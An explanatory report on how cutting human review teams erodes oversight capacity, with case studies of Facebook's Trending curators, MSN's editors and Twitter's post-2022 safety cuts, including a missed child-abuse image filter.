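# What Oversight Capacity Organizations Lose When They Cut Human Review Teams

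## What human review teams do and why organizations cut them

A human review team consists of people an organization employs or contracts to judge what an automated system has produced or flagged. Reviewers look at social network posts that may break the rules, or work for AI developers, scoring models' answers or trying to provoke bad ones. King and Gotimer (2020) recall in *How We Review Content* that Facebook's early system relied on users to report posts, which staff then reviewed one at a time. Software now removes most violating posts before anyone reports them, but Facebook's parent company, Meta, still has many human reviewers. Its page *Detecting violations* puts the number at over 15,000, though the page is undated and may predate the company's latest cuts.

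Since 2016, several organizations have dismissed large parts of their review teams, often arguing that software could do the work. What they lose depends on all the work the teams did, most of which users don't see.

### How a post moves through review

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a former classmate with a cruel nickname under it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes how a model first predicts whether a post is abusive, and a separate program then deletes it, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a reviewer. YouTube lets its software act alone only when confidence is high; in most cases the software flags the video to a trained person. Bullying depends on how two people know each other, which software can rarely determine, so this post probably goes to a person too. A report from the classmate could also send it to a reviewer.

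The post then joins a queue. Meta orders its queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast people are sharing it and how likely it is to break a rule. A post with forty views may wait a long time or never be reviewed. King and Gotimer, both Facebook managers, announced in 2020 that reviewers would see fewer low-severity reports about posts few people were viewing.

A reviewer who does open it decides whether the nickname is abuse or a joke between friends. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) estimates that reviewers have roughly 10 to 30 seconds for each decision. They may make thousands in a shift. If the post is removed, its author can appeal, and at YouTube a person reviews the appeal. Cases that the reviewer cannot settle go to someone with more expertise or authority, a step called escalation. Meta's *How review teams work*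 lists specialists in the operations department and the staff who write content policy as the people who receive these cases.

Sometimes an appeal or escalation shows that the reviewer correctly applied a bad rule. Policy staff then have to rewrite the rule, someone has to teach reviewers the new version, and engineers have to adjust the software to match. Ill-fitting rules are among the most likely causes of a broad drop in quality, according to *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust and Safety Professional Association.

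### Checking the software and teaching it

Reviewers also do two jobs that outsiders rarely see. The first is checking decisions that nobody has complained about. Reviewers take a random selection of decisions made by software or by colleagues, called an audit sample, and decide each case again. The TSPA guide also describes quality teams adding cases with known answers to the ordinary queue to see whether reviewers decide them correctly. Appeals are a cheaper but one-sided check, because people appeal mostly when a platform has removed something of theirs. Appeals therefore reveal wrongful removals but seldom abusive posts that were left up.

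The other job is supplying reference labels, the human judgments that engineers treat as correct answers when they train or measure software. Many of these labels come from ordinary review. When reviewers remove a post, they mark which rule it broke, and Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that the company uses those marks to improve its detection models. Other labels come from specialists, such as the experts at the image-sharing site Pinterest who maintain a "golden set" of cases. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) presents this set as the benchmark for both human and AI moderators.

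All of this work contributes to an organization's oversight capacity, which is its ability to notice that a system is failing, judge the case correctly and get the failure fixed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in the last quarter of 2025. Dealing with such a bug requires all three abilities, because someone has to notice the increase, someone has to establish that the removed posts were harmless, and someone has to find the bug and have the authority to change the code. An organization can keep the first two abilities and lose the third. According to the TSPA guide, inspections and appeals can likewise detect a problem but cannot solve it.

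### Precision, recall and prevalence

Three measurements describe how well a review system works. For example, a platform might receive 100,000 posts in a day, of which 1,000 break its rules. Its review system removes 800 posts, 720 of them correctly.

- **Precision** is the share of removals that were right: 720 of 800, or 90%.
- **Recall** is the share of all violations that the system caught: 720 of 1,000, or 72%. The other 280 stay up.
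- **Prevalence** is the share of all views that fell on violating posts. If users viewed posts 10 million times that day, and 20,000 of those views were of violating posts, prevalence is 0.2%.

If one of the 280 missed posts had gone viral and received another 80,000 of the 10 million views, prevalence would have been 1%, with precision and recall unchanged. This is why Facebook (2019) argued for counting views and compared prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

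Precision is the easiest of the three to estimate, because reviewers only have to recheck a sample of the 800 removals. According to Meta's *Precision*, two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties. Recall is much harder to estimate, because reviewers have to look for the 280 misses among 99,200 posts that are still up, and a random sample of 1,000 of those posts would contain about three misses. The team must either draw a very large sample or oversample risky posts and correct the estimate for the oversampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that takes the second approach to estimate prevalence. An AI model labels the daily sample, and the system checks the model against a set of trusted labels.

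The meaning of a published figure depends on its denominator. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. A few months earlier, Meta had reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of removals and the second is a share of all content. In the example above, the 80 wrongful removals are 10% of removals and 0.08% of posts. The automation share, the portion of removals that software made or first flagged, does not count missed violations.

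The measurements also depend on the people who label the samples. Instagram's measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changed workflows. If that is right, the earlier labellers missed about a third of what they should have counted.

### Who does the work

Most large platforms divide the work between their own employees and contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) notes that Meta has long paid firms such as Accenture to supply moderators. TikTok uses several such firms alongside its own staff. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024) found that some moderators at the contractor Teleperformance in Colombia earned as little as £235 a month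 in 2022, against about £2,000 for moderators in Britain. Contractors' staff are not on the platform's payroll, so a company can cut thousands of reviewers by letting a contract lapse, without announcing any layoffs of its own.

Moderators, whoever employs them, are the most visible part of what companies call trust and safety (Meta calls it "integrity"). Policy staff write the rules and settle escalated cases, while engineers and data scientists build the detection models, queues and reporting tools. The press may use the same term for a cut to any of these groups, but the effects differ. Cutting moderators reduces the number of cases that get a human decision, while cutting engineers may not make those decisions worse but leaves broken tools unrepaired.

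AI labs have their own versions of these jobs. Human raters score a model's answers or pick the better of two, and developers use the ratings to train and evaluate the model. Red-teamers look for ways to make the model fail. Unlike moderators, who judge material that other people have made, red-teamers have to get the model to produce the material, which takes some inventiveness. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes their routine of getting past the model's safeguards, documenting the output and how harmful it could be, and then starting again. Labs increasingly give part of the raters' work to automated graders, which are AI models that score other models' outputs.

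### The reasons for cutting

Cost is the obvious motive for cutting review teams, though companies tend to give other reasons. Meta's shift to AI moderation should save it billions a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes reporting by the Financial Times. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and points to quality. When TikTok emailed British staff in October 2024 to tell them their jobs were at risk, it promised "greater accuracy, consistency, and scalability" from technology. It also said it would work more closely with outside contractors, so some of the saving may come from cheaper labour abroad rather than from software.

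The quality argument is serious. In tests that Meta (2026) reported in March, new AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Part of the advantage comes from combining signals. A login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile each look harmless to a person checking the account, but together they suggest a thief. The systems also work in languages that 98% of people online speak, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. However, Meta determines whether a system is better by comparing its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers (Meta, *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, 2026), so even by its own account it still needs some very good reviewers.

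Software is also faster and more consistent than human reviewers. People upload hundreds of hours of video to YouTube every minute, more than any workforce could watch. Teams in different offices can also start applying rules differently. The TSPA guide gives the example of an office that never received a training update, where a whole group of reviewers then makes the same mistake. Software applies one standard everywhere, but any error in that standard is also repeated everywhere.

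Accusations of bias can also lead companies to cut reviewers. Critics sometimes accuse particular reviewers of political bias, as happened to Facebook's trending-news editors in 2016, and a company may hope that an algorithm will look neutral. Other critics object to moderation itself. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the internet rights group APC, describes how Elon Musk recast moderation as "censorship" after buying Twitter. Automation does not answer that objection, because these critics want less content removed, whether by people or by software.

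The last reason is the harm to reviewers, who may spend hours a day looking at killings and child abuse. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit over that harm. The settlement covered 11,250 moderators and provided at least $1,000 for each and up to $50,000 for those diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), according to The Daily Beast's *Facebook Agrees to Pay $52 Million in Settlement With Moderators*.

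The best clinical evidence comes from Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*. They gave questionnaires to 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Of these, 25.9% scored above the threshold for probable PTSD and 48.5% above the threshold for probable depression, several times the usual rates in the general population. The researchers also had trained interviewers diagnose 19 moderators near Seattle and a comparison group of 26 data labellers and technical-support workers. Five of the 19 moderators had passed the PTSD threshold on the questionnaire, but the interviewers found current PTSD in only one. Three of the 19 had a current mood disorder, against none of the comparison group. So questionnaires probably overstate PTSD in this work, while the excess of depression looks more solid, although 19 people is a small sample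 for both conclusions. Nobody had examined these moderators before they took the job, so the study cannot show that the job made them ill.

It is also unclear how much the amount of exposure matters. Gauthier and colleagues found that daily hours spent on distressing material did not predict symptoms, though few of their subjects spent more than about four hours a day on it. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company and found moderate-to-severe distress in 24.4%. Those who encountered distressing material every day had clearly worse scores.

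Meta says that software handles obviously graphic material well and that people do better on ambiguous cases. The injury argument is therefore strongest for automating the review of obviously graphic material. It has little bearing on the jobs of people who hear appeals about bullying, write policy or repair the tools, so it does not justify cutting review teams across the board. Some exposure would remain even with automation, since somebody has to label the graphic examples that train and test the software.

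### The main cases, by date

- **August 2016:** Facebook dismisses the contract editors who run its trending-news list.
- **March 2020:** Facebook, YouTube and Twitter send reviewers home at the start of the pandemic.
- **October 2022 to 2023:** Twitter cuts its trust and safety staff after its sale to Elon Musk.
- **October 2024:** TikTok puts at least 125 British moderation and safety jobs at risk and lays off about 500 people in Malaysia.
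- **February 2025 and July 2026:** TikTok makes further cuts in Asia and Europe, which The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reported.
- **March to May 2026:** Meta announces that it will rely less on outside moderators, then that it will cut 8,000 jobs, some of them in its integrity teams.

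## The unwritten judgment of Facebook's trending-news editors

Trending was a short list of news topics in the top right corner of Facebook's site. Software proposed the topics, and about two dozen contractors in New York, most of them journalists, decided which ones to publish. Facebook dismissed them all in August 2016, and within three days the list was promoting a false story. The team was much smaller than the ones Twitter and Meta later cut, but it is better documented because someone leaked its internal guidelines to the press. Those guidelines make it possible to compare Facebook's written rules with what the editors did.

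### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people use in their work but have not written down, and often cannot fully write down. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that most people can pick out a friend's face among thousands of strangers, but few could explain how.

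The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in physics laboratories. In the early 1970s he studied groups trying to build a new type of laser, and none of them got one to work from published papers alone. The groups that succeeded had personal contact with people who had already built one.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorted such knowledge by the reason it stays unwritten:

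- **Relational** tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done it, perhaps because it is a secret or because nobody realized that a newcomer would need it.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge depends on the body. Physicists can write out the rule for balancing a bicycle, but reading it doesn't help anyone ride.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by taking part. Cycling through traffic requires it, because drivers and cyclists expect different things of each other in different countries. Collins argued that nobody knows how to write this kind down.

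An editor's news sense is partly relational and partly collective. Knowing that a particular website invents stories is relational, because anyone could put that site on a list. Recognizing that a deadpan article about a football team is a joke, or that a report about a politician is too good to be true, is mostly collective, because it depends on how politicians, comedians and news outlets are behaving that year.

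A company planning layoffs can ask its staff to write down the relational part before they leave. To keep the collective part, it needs people who belong to the trade or software that has learned from enough of their work. Such software was a remote prospect in 2016. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and pick up a good deal that nobody ever turned into rules, so the collective part is a weaker barrier to automation than when Collins described it.

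### What the curators did

Osofsky (2016) gives Facebook's own account of the process in *Information About Trending Topics*. An algorithm identified topics that people mentioned often and whose mentions had risen sharply. A second program scanned news sites for breaking stories. The results went into a queue, which contractors called curators reviewed.

Much of the queue was junk. For example, people talk about #lunch every day at lunchtime, so software that looks for spikes will keep proposing it. Osofsky said reviewers rejected about 40% of topics as noise, but former curators gave higher estimates. One told Slate (2016) that the team turned down four or five topics for each one it accepted, which implies a rejection rate of around 80%. Another told Slate that only about 20 in every 50 matched a real news event, which implies a rate of around 60%. These figures are recollections, and they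 may include rejections that Facebook didn't count as noise.

When a topic survived, the curator worked out which event lay behind it, wrote a headline and a three-sentence summary, and chose a picture and a main article. The usual target was 20 topics a day, according to Gizmodo's *Want to Know What Facebook Really Thinks of Journalists?*

The written rules covered a lot of this. Curators had to confirm each description with at least three outlets from a list of more than a thousand. They could block a topic that duplicated another or had no real event behind it, and they could add one in certain circumstances. Quartz's *Leaked documents show Facebook’s trending stories are often hand-picked by humans* describes four levels of importance. The highest, "nuclear", was for stories that come along one to three times a year. Some rules were very specific. The Awl's *If You Trend It, They Will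 Click* quotes an example in which the basketball player LeBron James is trending before a game but hasn't yet done anything in it, and the curator should set a short timer and look again later.

Facebook's companion document, *In the Story*, gave curators even more detailed instructions for choosing the posts to show beside each topic. For example, if Miley Cyrus talks about her boyfriend in *People*, the magazine is not part of the story, but if she appears on its cover, it is. Curators had a target of one minute for a sports result and three to five minutes for a major story. Facebook still expected some cases to need an experienced colleague, and at several points the instructions required curators to escalate, for instance to a copy editor when a post was more than three days old or to a shift lead when it was unclear whether a journalist had become part of the news.

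No written rule covered other parts of the job. "There was no real standard for measuring what qualified as news", one curator said. Curators told Gizmodo that they regularly avoided Breitbart, The Blaze and World Star Hip Hop, although nobody had explicitly told them to suppress those sites. (A later Gizmodo article says they had been told to avoid them.) When the software attached a poor source to a real event, curators replaced the source with a better one.

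Checking for hoaxes relied partly on written rules and partly on judgment. The guidelines required corroboration, but the curator had to decide which stories looked suspicious and how long to keep digging. Adam Schrader, who worked on the team for four months, told Digiday in *'A petri dish of bullshit'* that fake stories turned up in the tool almost daily. He and another former curator recalled a trending video that appeared to show an eagle carrying off a child but turned out to be fake.

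Very little of this knowledge seems to have reached the software. Many curators believed they were there to train the algorithm, and according to the guidelines Motherboard reviewed, engineers would track certain corrections and fix the underlying problem. But the curators Slate interviewed had no direct contact with the engineers, and one who had been there for nearly a year noticed no improvement in the topics the algorithm proposed. An engineer can see from a rejection that something was wrong with a topic, but the curator's reason for doubting it isn't recorded unless somebody asks.

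### From the bias accusation to the Megyn Kelly story

On 9 May 2016 Gizmodo reported claims by former curators that colleagues had kept popular conservative stories off the list. Senate Republicans demanded an explanation. On 12 May The Guardian published the leaked guidelines, and Facebook released its current version. The leaked documents contained no instruction to promote or suppress a political view, as Fisher (2016) pointed out in the magazine Reason, but they did contradict Facebook's claim that topics trended organically.

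Later that month, Facebook's general counsel reported that an internal inquiry had found no evidence of systematic bias but could not exclude isolated or unintentional cases (Stretch, 2016, *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics*). The inquiry examined 3,000 reviewer decisions, according to eWeek's *Facebook to Thune*, and found that curators had accepted liberal and conservative topics at virtually identical rates. Equal rates are fair, however, only if the two sets of topics were equally newsworthy. Stretch also acknowledged that, until July 2015, written guidance to reviewers may have delayed or blocked topics that major news organizations weren't covering, according to FGGAM's *The Hill Technology*, a repost of The Hill's reporting.

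Facebook responded with refresher training and closer supervision, and it dropped its lists of approved outlets. On 26 August it went much further, announcing in *Search FYI* that Trending would become more automated so that it could cover more topics and countries. The company said it had always wanted to do this and was doing it sooner because of feedback it had received that year. The change would also let the team make "fewer individual decisions".

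The contractors learned at 4 pm that day that they had lost their jobs and had to leave the building by 5 pm, which left no time for a handover, according to Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news*. Quartz first reported that 15 to 18 people lost their jobs. The later figure was 26 (19 curators and 7 copy editors), according to a passage from The Atlantic reproduced in Pixel Envy's *Facebook Trending Stories Are Now Guided Programmatically, Obviously*. The copy editors had handled escalated cases, so Facebook lost the curators and the people who advised them in the same hour.

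By Sunday evening, 28 August, the name of Megyn Kelly, then a Fox News presenter, was trending. The accompanying headline called her a traitor and falsely claimed that she had backed Hillary Clinton and that Fox had thrown her out for it. The story came from a partisan site, endingthefed.com, and got 200,000 likes. The Washington Times (2016) noted that it misspelled Kelly's name in the second sentence. The Atlantic reported that the topic trended until early Monday morning, while BuzzFeed News reported that it trended for nearly 24 hours, so the detection lag (the time between the start of a failure and the organization noticing it) was somewhere between a night and a day.

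Facebook apologized on Monday. A spokeswoman told Slate that the Trending review team had accepted the topic over the weekend because enough articles and posts mentioned it, and that a second review had found it inaccurate. The company promised to get better at detecting hoaxes and satire.

### The Washington Post's audit

To check whether the Kelly story was an isolated case, reporters at The Washington Post then logged every news story that trended on four Facebook accounts during the workdays from 31 August to 22 September. Their article, which the Daily Herald carried as *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*, counts five stories that were "indisputably fake" and three that were "profoundly inaccurate". One, from a site with "fakingnews" in its address, described magical powers in the new iPhone. Another, from a tabloid, claimed that the attacks of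 11 September 2001 were a controlled demolition. A third was a joke about the Buffalo Bills from a well-known satirical site. Press releases, blog posts and links to the iTunes store also trended regularly.

Eight bad stories in about 16 workdays is about one every other workday, which is a lot for a list that Facebook presented as the day's important news. The true number was probably higher, because Facebook personalized the list and the reporters watched only four versions of it, during office hours.

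The audit cannot show how much worse Trending had become, because nobody had made the same count while the curators were there. The article also doesn't give the total number of stories logged, so there is no error rate to compare. Schrader's memory of fakes turning up almost daily offers a rough check. If they kept arriving at that pace, and the Post's four accounts saw one every other day, the new reviewers were letting a large share through. But the comparison is loose, because Schrader was describing what entered the queue, while the Post recorded what appeared on four accounts.

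### Numbers, skill or permission

According to Slate, Facebook replaced the journalists with a new team that had "operations and technical skillsets," and a member of that team looked at the Kelly topic and approved it. So the failure wasn't simply a shortage of reviewers. The new team still removed ordinary noise such as #lunch. Facebook's Signal tool for journalists displayed topics before and after approval, and the Post's reporters found the unapproved list an indecipherable mass of place names, sports teams and conspiracy theories. But the team missed false stories that looked like news.

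It is tempting to conclude that the loss was one of skill. But Facebook had changed the job along with the people doing it.

| | Before 26 August 2016 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers** | 19 curators and 7 copy editors | Technical and operations staff; number undisclosed |
| **Test for a topic** | Verify it independently, using other news sources | Accept it if it has three recent articles from any source, or one recent article and five related posts |
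| **Main article** | Curator could reject the software's choice | Software chooses, and reviewers don't check the link |
| **Description** | Curator writes it | Software takes an excerpt from the article |

The new test was especially bad at catching hoaxes. BuzzFeed News pointed out that partisan and fake news sites constantly copy each other's stories, so a fake story that catches on soon appears in three articles. Three reports are good evidence only if the reporters worked independently. The old list of a thousand outlets had at least limited which sites could corroborate a story.

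An experienced curator bound by the new rule would have had little reason to reject the Kelly topic, however obvious the hoax. Some evidence from before the dismissals suggests that the redesign did damage by itself. Facebook tested the stripped-down version while the old team was still at work, and curators found that they could only approve or reject a topic, even when its attached source was endingthefed.com. One of them told Slate that feedback from test users was overwhelmingly negative. But the complaints he described were about missing context, misspelled headlines and wrong numbers, and he didn't mention hoaxes.

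Other evidence points towards skill. Facebook had announced in May that it would drop its lists of approved outlets, and most of Schrader's four months came after that. If he is right that the team kept catching fakes through the summer, the curators did so largely without the lists. The new reviewers also recognized the Kelly story as false when they looked again, but this is only weak evidence, because Ingram (2016) notes in *Why Getting Rid of Human Editors Won’t Solve Facebook’s Bias Problem* that journalists and other users had already called it out.

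Most likely, Facebook's review team lost both skill and the permission to use it, and losing the permission was enough to let the Kelly story through. The company had chosen to have its reviewers make fewer judgments, and a reviewer's suspicion is of little use if the reviewer may not act on it. Facebook could have separated the two effects by having the new team work under the old rules for a few weeks, but there is no sign that it tried.

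The editors had mostly learned to judge news before they came to Facebook, at places like Bloomberg, MSNBC and the New York Daily News. None of the dismissed contractors had been at Facebook for 18 months, and Schrader was catching hoaxes within four months. At Facebook they learned how the tool behaved. One former member of the team told the Post that the fakes were predictable to anyone who had spent time with "the actual functionality of the product, not just the code". Facebook lost that knowledge when it dismissed them, but a company can regain general news judgment by hiring journalists, as Facebook did for its news tab in 2019.

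Facebook first changed the software. In *Continuing Our Updates to Trending*, Cathcart (2017) announced that the algorithm would count how many publishers were covering a topic, so that a single popular post could no longer make it trend. Cathcart said this might help against hoaxes, though publishers who copy one another could still defeat it. Everyone in a region would also see the same list, which made it easier for outsiders to check. The update came five months after the Kelly story, which a curator with the old powers could have removed in a minute. Facebook closed Trending in June 2018.

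### The former curators' account and the case against it

Schrader called the team "the barrier that kept the fake news from trending" and credited its fact-checking and news judgment. Three other curators separately told Slate that the software had been nowhere near ready to replace them. Mythili Sampathkumar, who had left earlier in the year, said the team had been Facebook's answer to its fake news problem all along, according to International Business Times.

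These witnesses had a stake in the story. They had lost their jobs or left on bad terms, and most spoke anonymously. They had worked to quotas, and many felt the company had treated them as disposable. Their agreement on the details and the Post's findings make the basic story credible, but nobody outside the team measured how many hoaxes it stopped. Reporters also watched Trending far more closely after the bias accusation, so an earlier mistake could more easily have gone unnoticed.

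Sampathkumar's claim is too broad in any case. Trending was a small list at the side of the page, and most false stories reached people through the News Feed, the main stream of posts, which the curators did not review. Poynter (2016) found at least five Facebook pages sharing versions of the Kelly hoax after the company had apologized for it, and one of those posts drew 17,000 reactions in October. The 26 curators in New York, who wrote summaries for Trending, would not have stopped those posts from spreading.

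Facebook also had a decent case for automating the feature. Curators were slow, as one of the two who spoke to Digiday admitted, and Facebook wanted to offer Trending in many more countries. Hiring a newsroom for each language would have been expensive, and each would have brought its own disputes about bias.

The most serious objection to unwritten judgment is that it is hard to check. A curator who skips endingthefed.com because it invents stories uses the same freedom as one who skips a legitimate conservative site out of distaste. Without a written standard for news, a supervisor has little to compare either decision with, which is presumably one reason Stretch could not rule out isolated bias. Facebook's critics had a fair complaint, even if the particular accusations were wrong.

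But automation only shifted this judgment to engineers, who decide what counts as news when they choose which signals the software should use. An essay by the Social Media Collective (2016) lists dozens of such choices behind Trending. In August 2014, when the list had less editing, most users' Trending lists showed the ice bucket challenge, a charity stunt, while people were protesting the police shooting of a black man in Ferguson, Missouri. The criticism led Facebook to rely more on editors.

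A better remedy would have been for the curators to record why they rejected each source, and for a second editor to recheck a sample of those decisions. Some of their knowledge, such as which sites regularly made things up, could have gone onto a list, but Facebook didn't want one. People at the company told BuzzFeed News that blacklisting even the worst fake news sites would be too close to editing. In Collins's terms, this was relational knowledge, and it stayed unwritten because writing it down would have meant defending it in public.

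### Microsoft's MSN editors

Microsoft made a similar change four years later at MSN, its news portal. In May 2020 contractors who chose and edited the site's stories learned that software would take over their work. The Seattle Times reported that this affected about 50 contractors in the United States, and The Guardian reported another 27 in Britain.

Within about two weeks, MSN illustrated an article about the singer Jade Thirlwall's experience of racism with a photograph of Leigh-Anne Pinnock, her bandmate in Little Mix. Microsoft blamed a new software feature that had picked a different image from the original article, but an editor who followed British pop music would have spotted the mistake at once. The Guardian reported that the remaining staff then had to watch for the newspaper's own story about the mistake and delete it, in case the software published that too.

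More errors followed in 2023, when a Microsoft travel guide recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists and MSN carried an obituary whose headline called a former basketball player "useless". As with Trending, outsiders happened to notice these examples, and there is no count of errors from the years when editors ran the site. The food bank article is the closest parallel to the Kelly story because Microsoft said it came from a combination of algorithms and human review.

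## Safeguards with no one in charge at Twitter after October 2022

Software took over decisions that editors had made at Facebook and MSN, whereas many of the people who left Twitter had kept the software itself working. Elon Musk bought the company on 27 October 2022, and by the end of May 2023 it had lost four-fifths of its safety engineers but only about an eighth of its outside moderators. (The company became X Corp., and it renamed the service X in July 2023.) In spring 2023, a filter meant to block known images of child sexual abuse let dozens of them through, and Twitter fixed it only after researchers at Stanford found the fault.

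### The jobs that went

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can require platforms to explain how they protect users. In June 2023 it sent X Corp. questions, and eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives the staffing figures X supplied in reply.

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust and safety staff, including contractors** | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
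| **Engineers working on trust and safety** | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| **Public policy staff** | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| **Moderators employed directly** | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| **Moderators employed by contractors** | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

The 30% in the top row gives a poor idea of what changed. Twitter had one safety engineer for about every ten moderators before the sale, and one for every 43 seven months later. It still had people to review reported tweets, though users typically waited longer. But it had far fewer people to repair its reporting tools and filters.

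Public policy staff deal with governments and community groups, so their departure weakened the company's outside contacts more than its decision-making. All three in Australia left, as did Twitter's only trust and safety employee in the country. X told eSafety that after these departures it had no formal dealings with Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander organizations up to the end of May 2023.

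X supplied these figures itself, and did so reluctantly. According to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, several of X's first answers were incorrect, irrelevant or badly incomplete, and X provided some of the missing information only after the deadline. It is also unclear how the categories overlap. X reported 111 trust and safety staff in the Asia-Pacific region but more than 2,000 moderators there, so the regional staff figure must exclude most moderators, and the worldwide figure of 4,062 might exclude them too. The change within each row is therefore more reliable than any sum of the rows.

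### Controls without owners

In security and privacy work, a control is a safeguard that a company has committed to keep running, such as a limit on which employees can open users' messages or a privacy review that every new product has to pass before launch. The control owner is the named person responsible for checking that the control still runs, reading its alerts and adapting it when other teams change the systems around it.

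Software safeguards need maintenance even when nobody changes them. The credentials that give one program access to another expire, and a team rebuilding another part of the site may cut off a filter's data without knowing the filter exists. If the person responsible for the safeguard has left, the alert may go to an inbox that nobody opens. The safeguard can then appear to work for months after it has failed, whereas the loss of a human reviewer is visible in a longer queue.

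The evidence about Twitter's controls comes from a September 2023 court filing in a dispute over an old privacy case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, placed Twitter under a privacy order in 2011. In 2022, before the sale, Twitter paid $150 million for violating that order and became subject to a new one. The FTC then investigated whether Twitter under Musk was meeting its obligations, and the Justice Department described the findings in the filing on the FTC's behalf.

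The filing drew on depositions of former executives because nearly everyone responsible for privacy or security had left Twitter before the FTC could question them. *Another Elon Musk book dropped on Tuesday* (Morris, 2023) quotes the main passages. After the mass departures, about half of the controls in the information security program had no designated owner. Damien Kieran, the former chief privacy officer, testified that nobody was responsible for about 37% of the privacy controls. Lea Kissner, the former chief information security officer, testified that the company had "effectively dismantled" some protections, including product launch reviews and controls on access to data. Twitter had paid the $150 million for misusing people's contact details. According to Axios' *DOJ*, Kissner also said the layoffs and other cost cutting had made it harder to ensure that the company used those details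 only for the purpose it had collected them for.

The percentages count safeguards with nobody in charge, which may still have worked. There is no matching count of safeguards that failed. Kissner and Kieran left soon after the sale, so they could not say whether X later put anyone in charge of the unassigned safeguards.

The mishaps in the testimony have a somewhat different cause. People who knew the right procedure were still there, but they lacked the authority to insist on it, much as Facebook's new Trending reviewers lacked the authority to reject a suspicious story. Twitter Blue sold the checkmark that used to show a verified identity, and Musk had it launched so fast that it skipped the usual security and privacy review. The security team had recommended ways to stop people from buying a checkmark to impersonate someone else, but Andrew Sayler, the former director of security engineering,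 testified that some of its recommendations were not followed. Impersonators bought checkmarks, and Twitter quickly suspended the service. According to CyberScoop's *Former Twitter executives*, Musk also ordered employees to move servers to a new data center without leaving them time to wipe the machines first, so the servers were moved with sensitive data on them.

In July 2023 X asked the court to end the order, arguing that the FTC's inquiry had "spiraled out of control and become tainted by bias". It also cited a deposition by an employee of Ernst & Young, its outside auditor, who alleged that the FTC had decided the outcome in advance. The Justice Department replied that X had cherry-picked the testimony, and that Ernst & Young had stopped working for X because the company did not support it properly. The department's filing is one side's argument in a lawsuit, and it relies on people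 who had left under a new owner they distrusted. But Kissner and Kieran ran the programs they described and gave their accounts in depositions, and the staffing figures, which X itself supplied, are consistent with those accounts.

### The filter that missed known images

Platforms can stop copies of an illegal image without anyone looking at it again. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearinghouse, and several other groups keep lists of digital signatures, called hashes, for images of child sexual abuse that people have already identified. When a user uploads a picture, the platform's software computes its hash and compares it with the lists. If it matches one, the platform can block the picture and report it. Most large sites use a Microsoft tool called PhotoDNA, which also recognizes copies that someone has resized or slightly altered.

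Hash matching is the part of review best suited to software because the program does not have to weigh context or interpret jokes. eSafety cites error rates as low as one in 50 billion for some hash-matching systems. It should have been the safeguard most likely to keep working after Twitter lost the people around it.

The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online platforms, discovered the failure by chance in early 2023 while investigating networks of Instagram and Twitter accounts whose owners, apparently teenagers, sold sexual images of themselves. *Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM* (child sexual abuse material) reported the results (Thiel, DiResta and Stamos, 2023). To avoid seeing or storing illegal pictures, the group ran everything it collected through PhotoDNA, sent any match to NCMEC and kept none of the images from Twitter.

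Techdirt's *Research Shows Twitter Was Missing Known Child Sex Abuse Material* (2023) reports that between 12 March and 20 May the group's scanner found more than 40 matches to lists of known child sex abuse images in a set of roughly 100,000 tweets. Some were among the worst images on the lists. A platform that scans its uploads against the same lists should produce no matches. The tweets came from searches for particular terms, so the figures do not give a rate for Twitter as a whole. Nobody outside the company knew the true number, which Alex Stamos, one of the researchers, thought might be anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands.

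The group had worked with Twitter's staff for years on foreign propaganda and child safety, but its first attempts to notify the company of the problem got no reply. The researchers wrote that they had no contacts left in trust and safety there and had to find an intermediary to arrange a briefing. Once they reached the handful of people who still worked on child safety, Twitter dealt with the problem, apparently by 20 May. The remaining staff could evidently judge the case and get it fixed, but Twitter had lost the ability to notice the problem on its own.

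Twitter has not publicly explained what broke, but such a filter could fail without setting off an alarm. For example, engineers might build a faster way to upload pictures that skips the scanner. The scanner would keep running without errors, but it would receive fewer pictures and find fewer matches, which would look the same on a chart as a fall in abuse. Someone responsible for the scanner who knew the usual number of matches would be suspicious. A better check would be to send the system a harmless test image every hour, with the image's hash on the list, and sound an alarm if it gets through, but someone has to set up that test and respond to the alarm.

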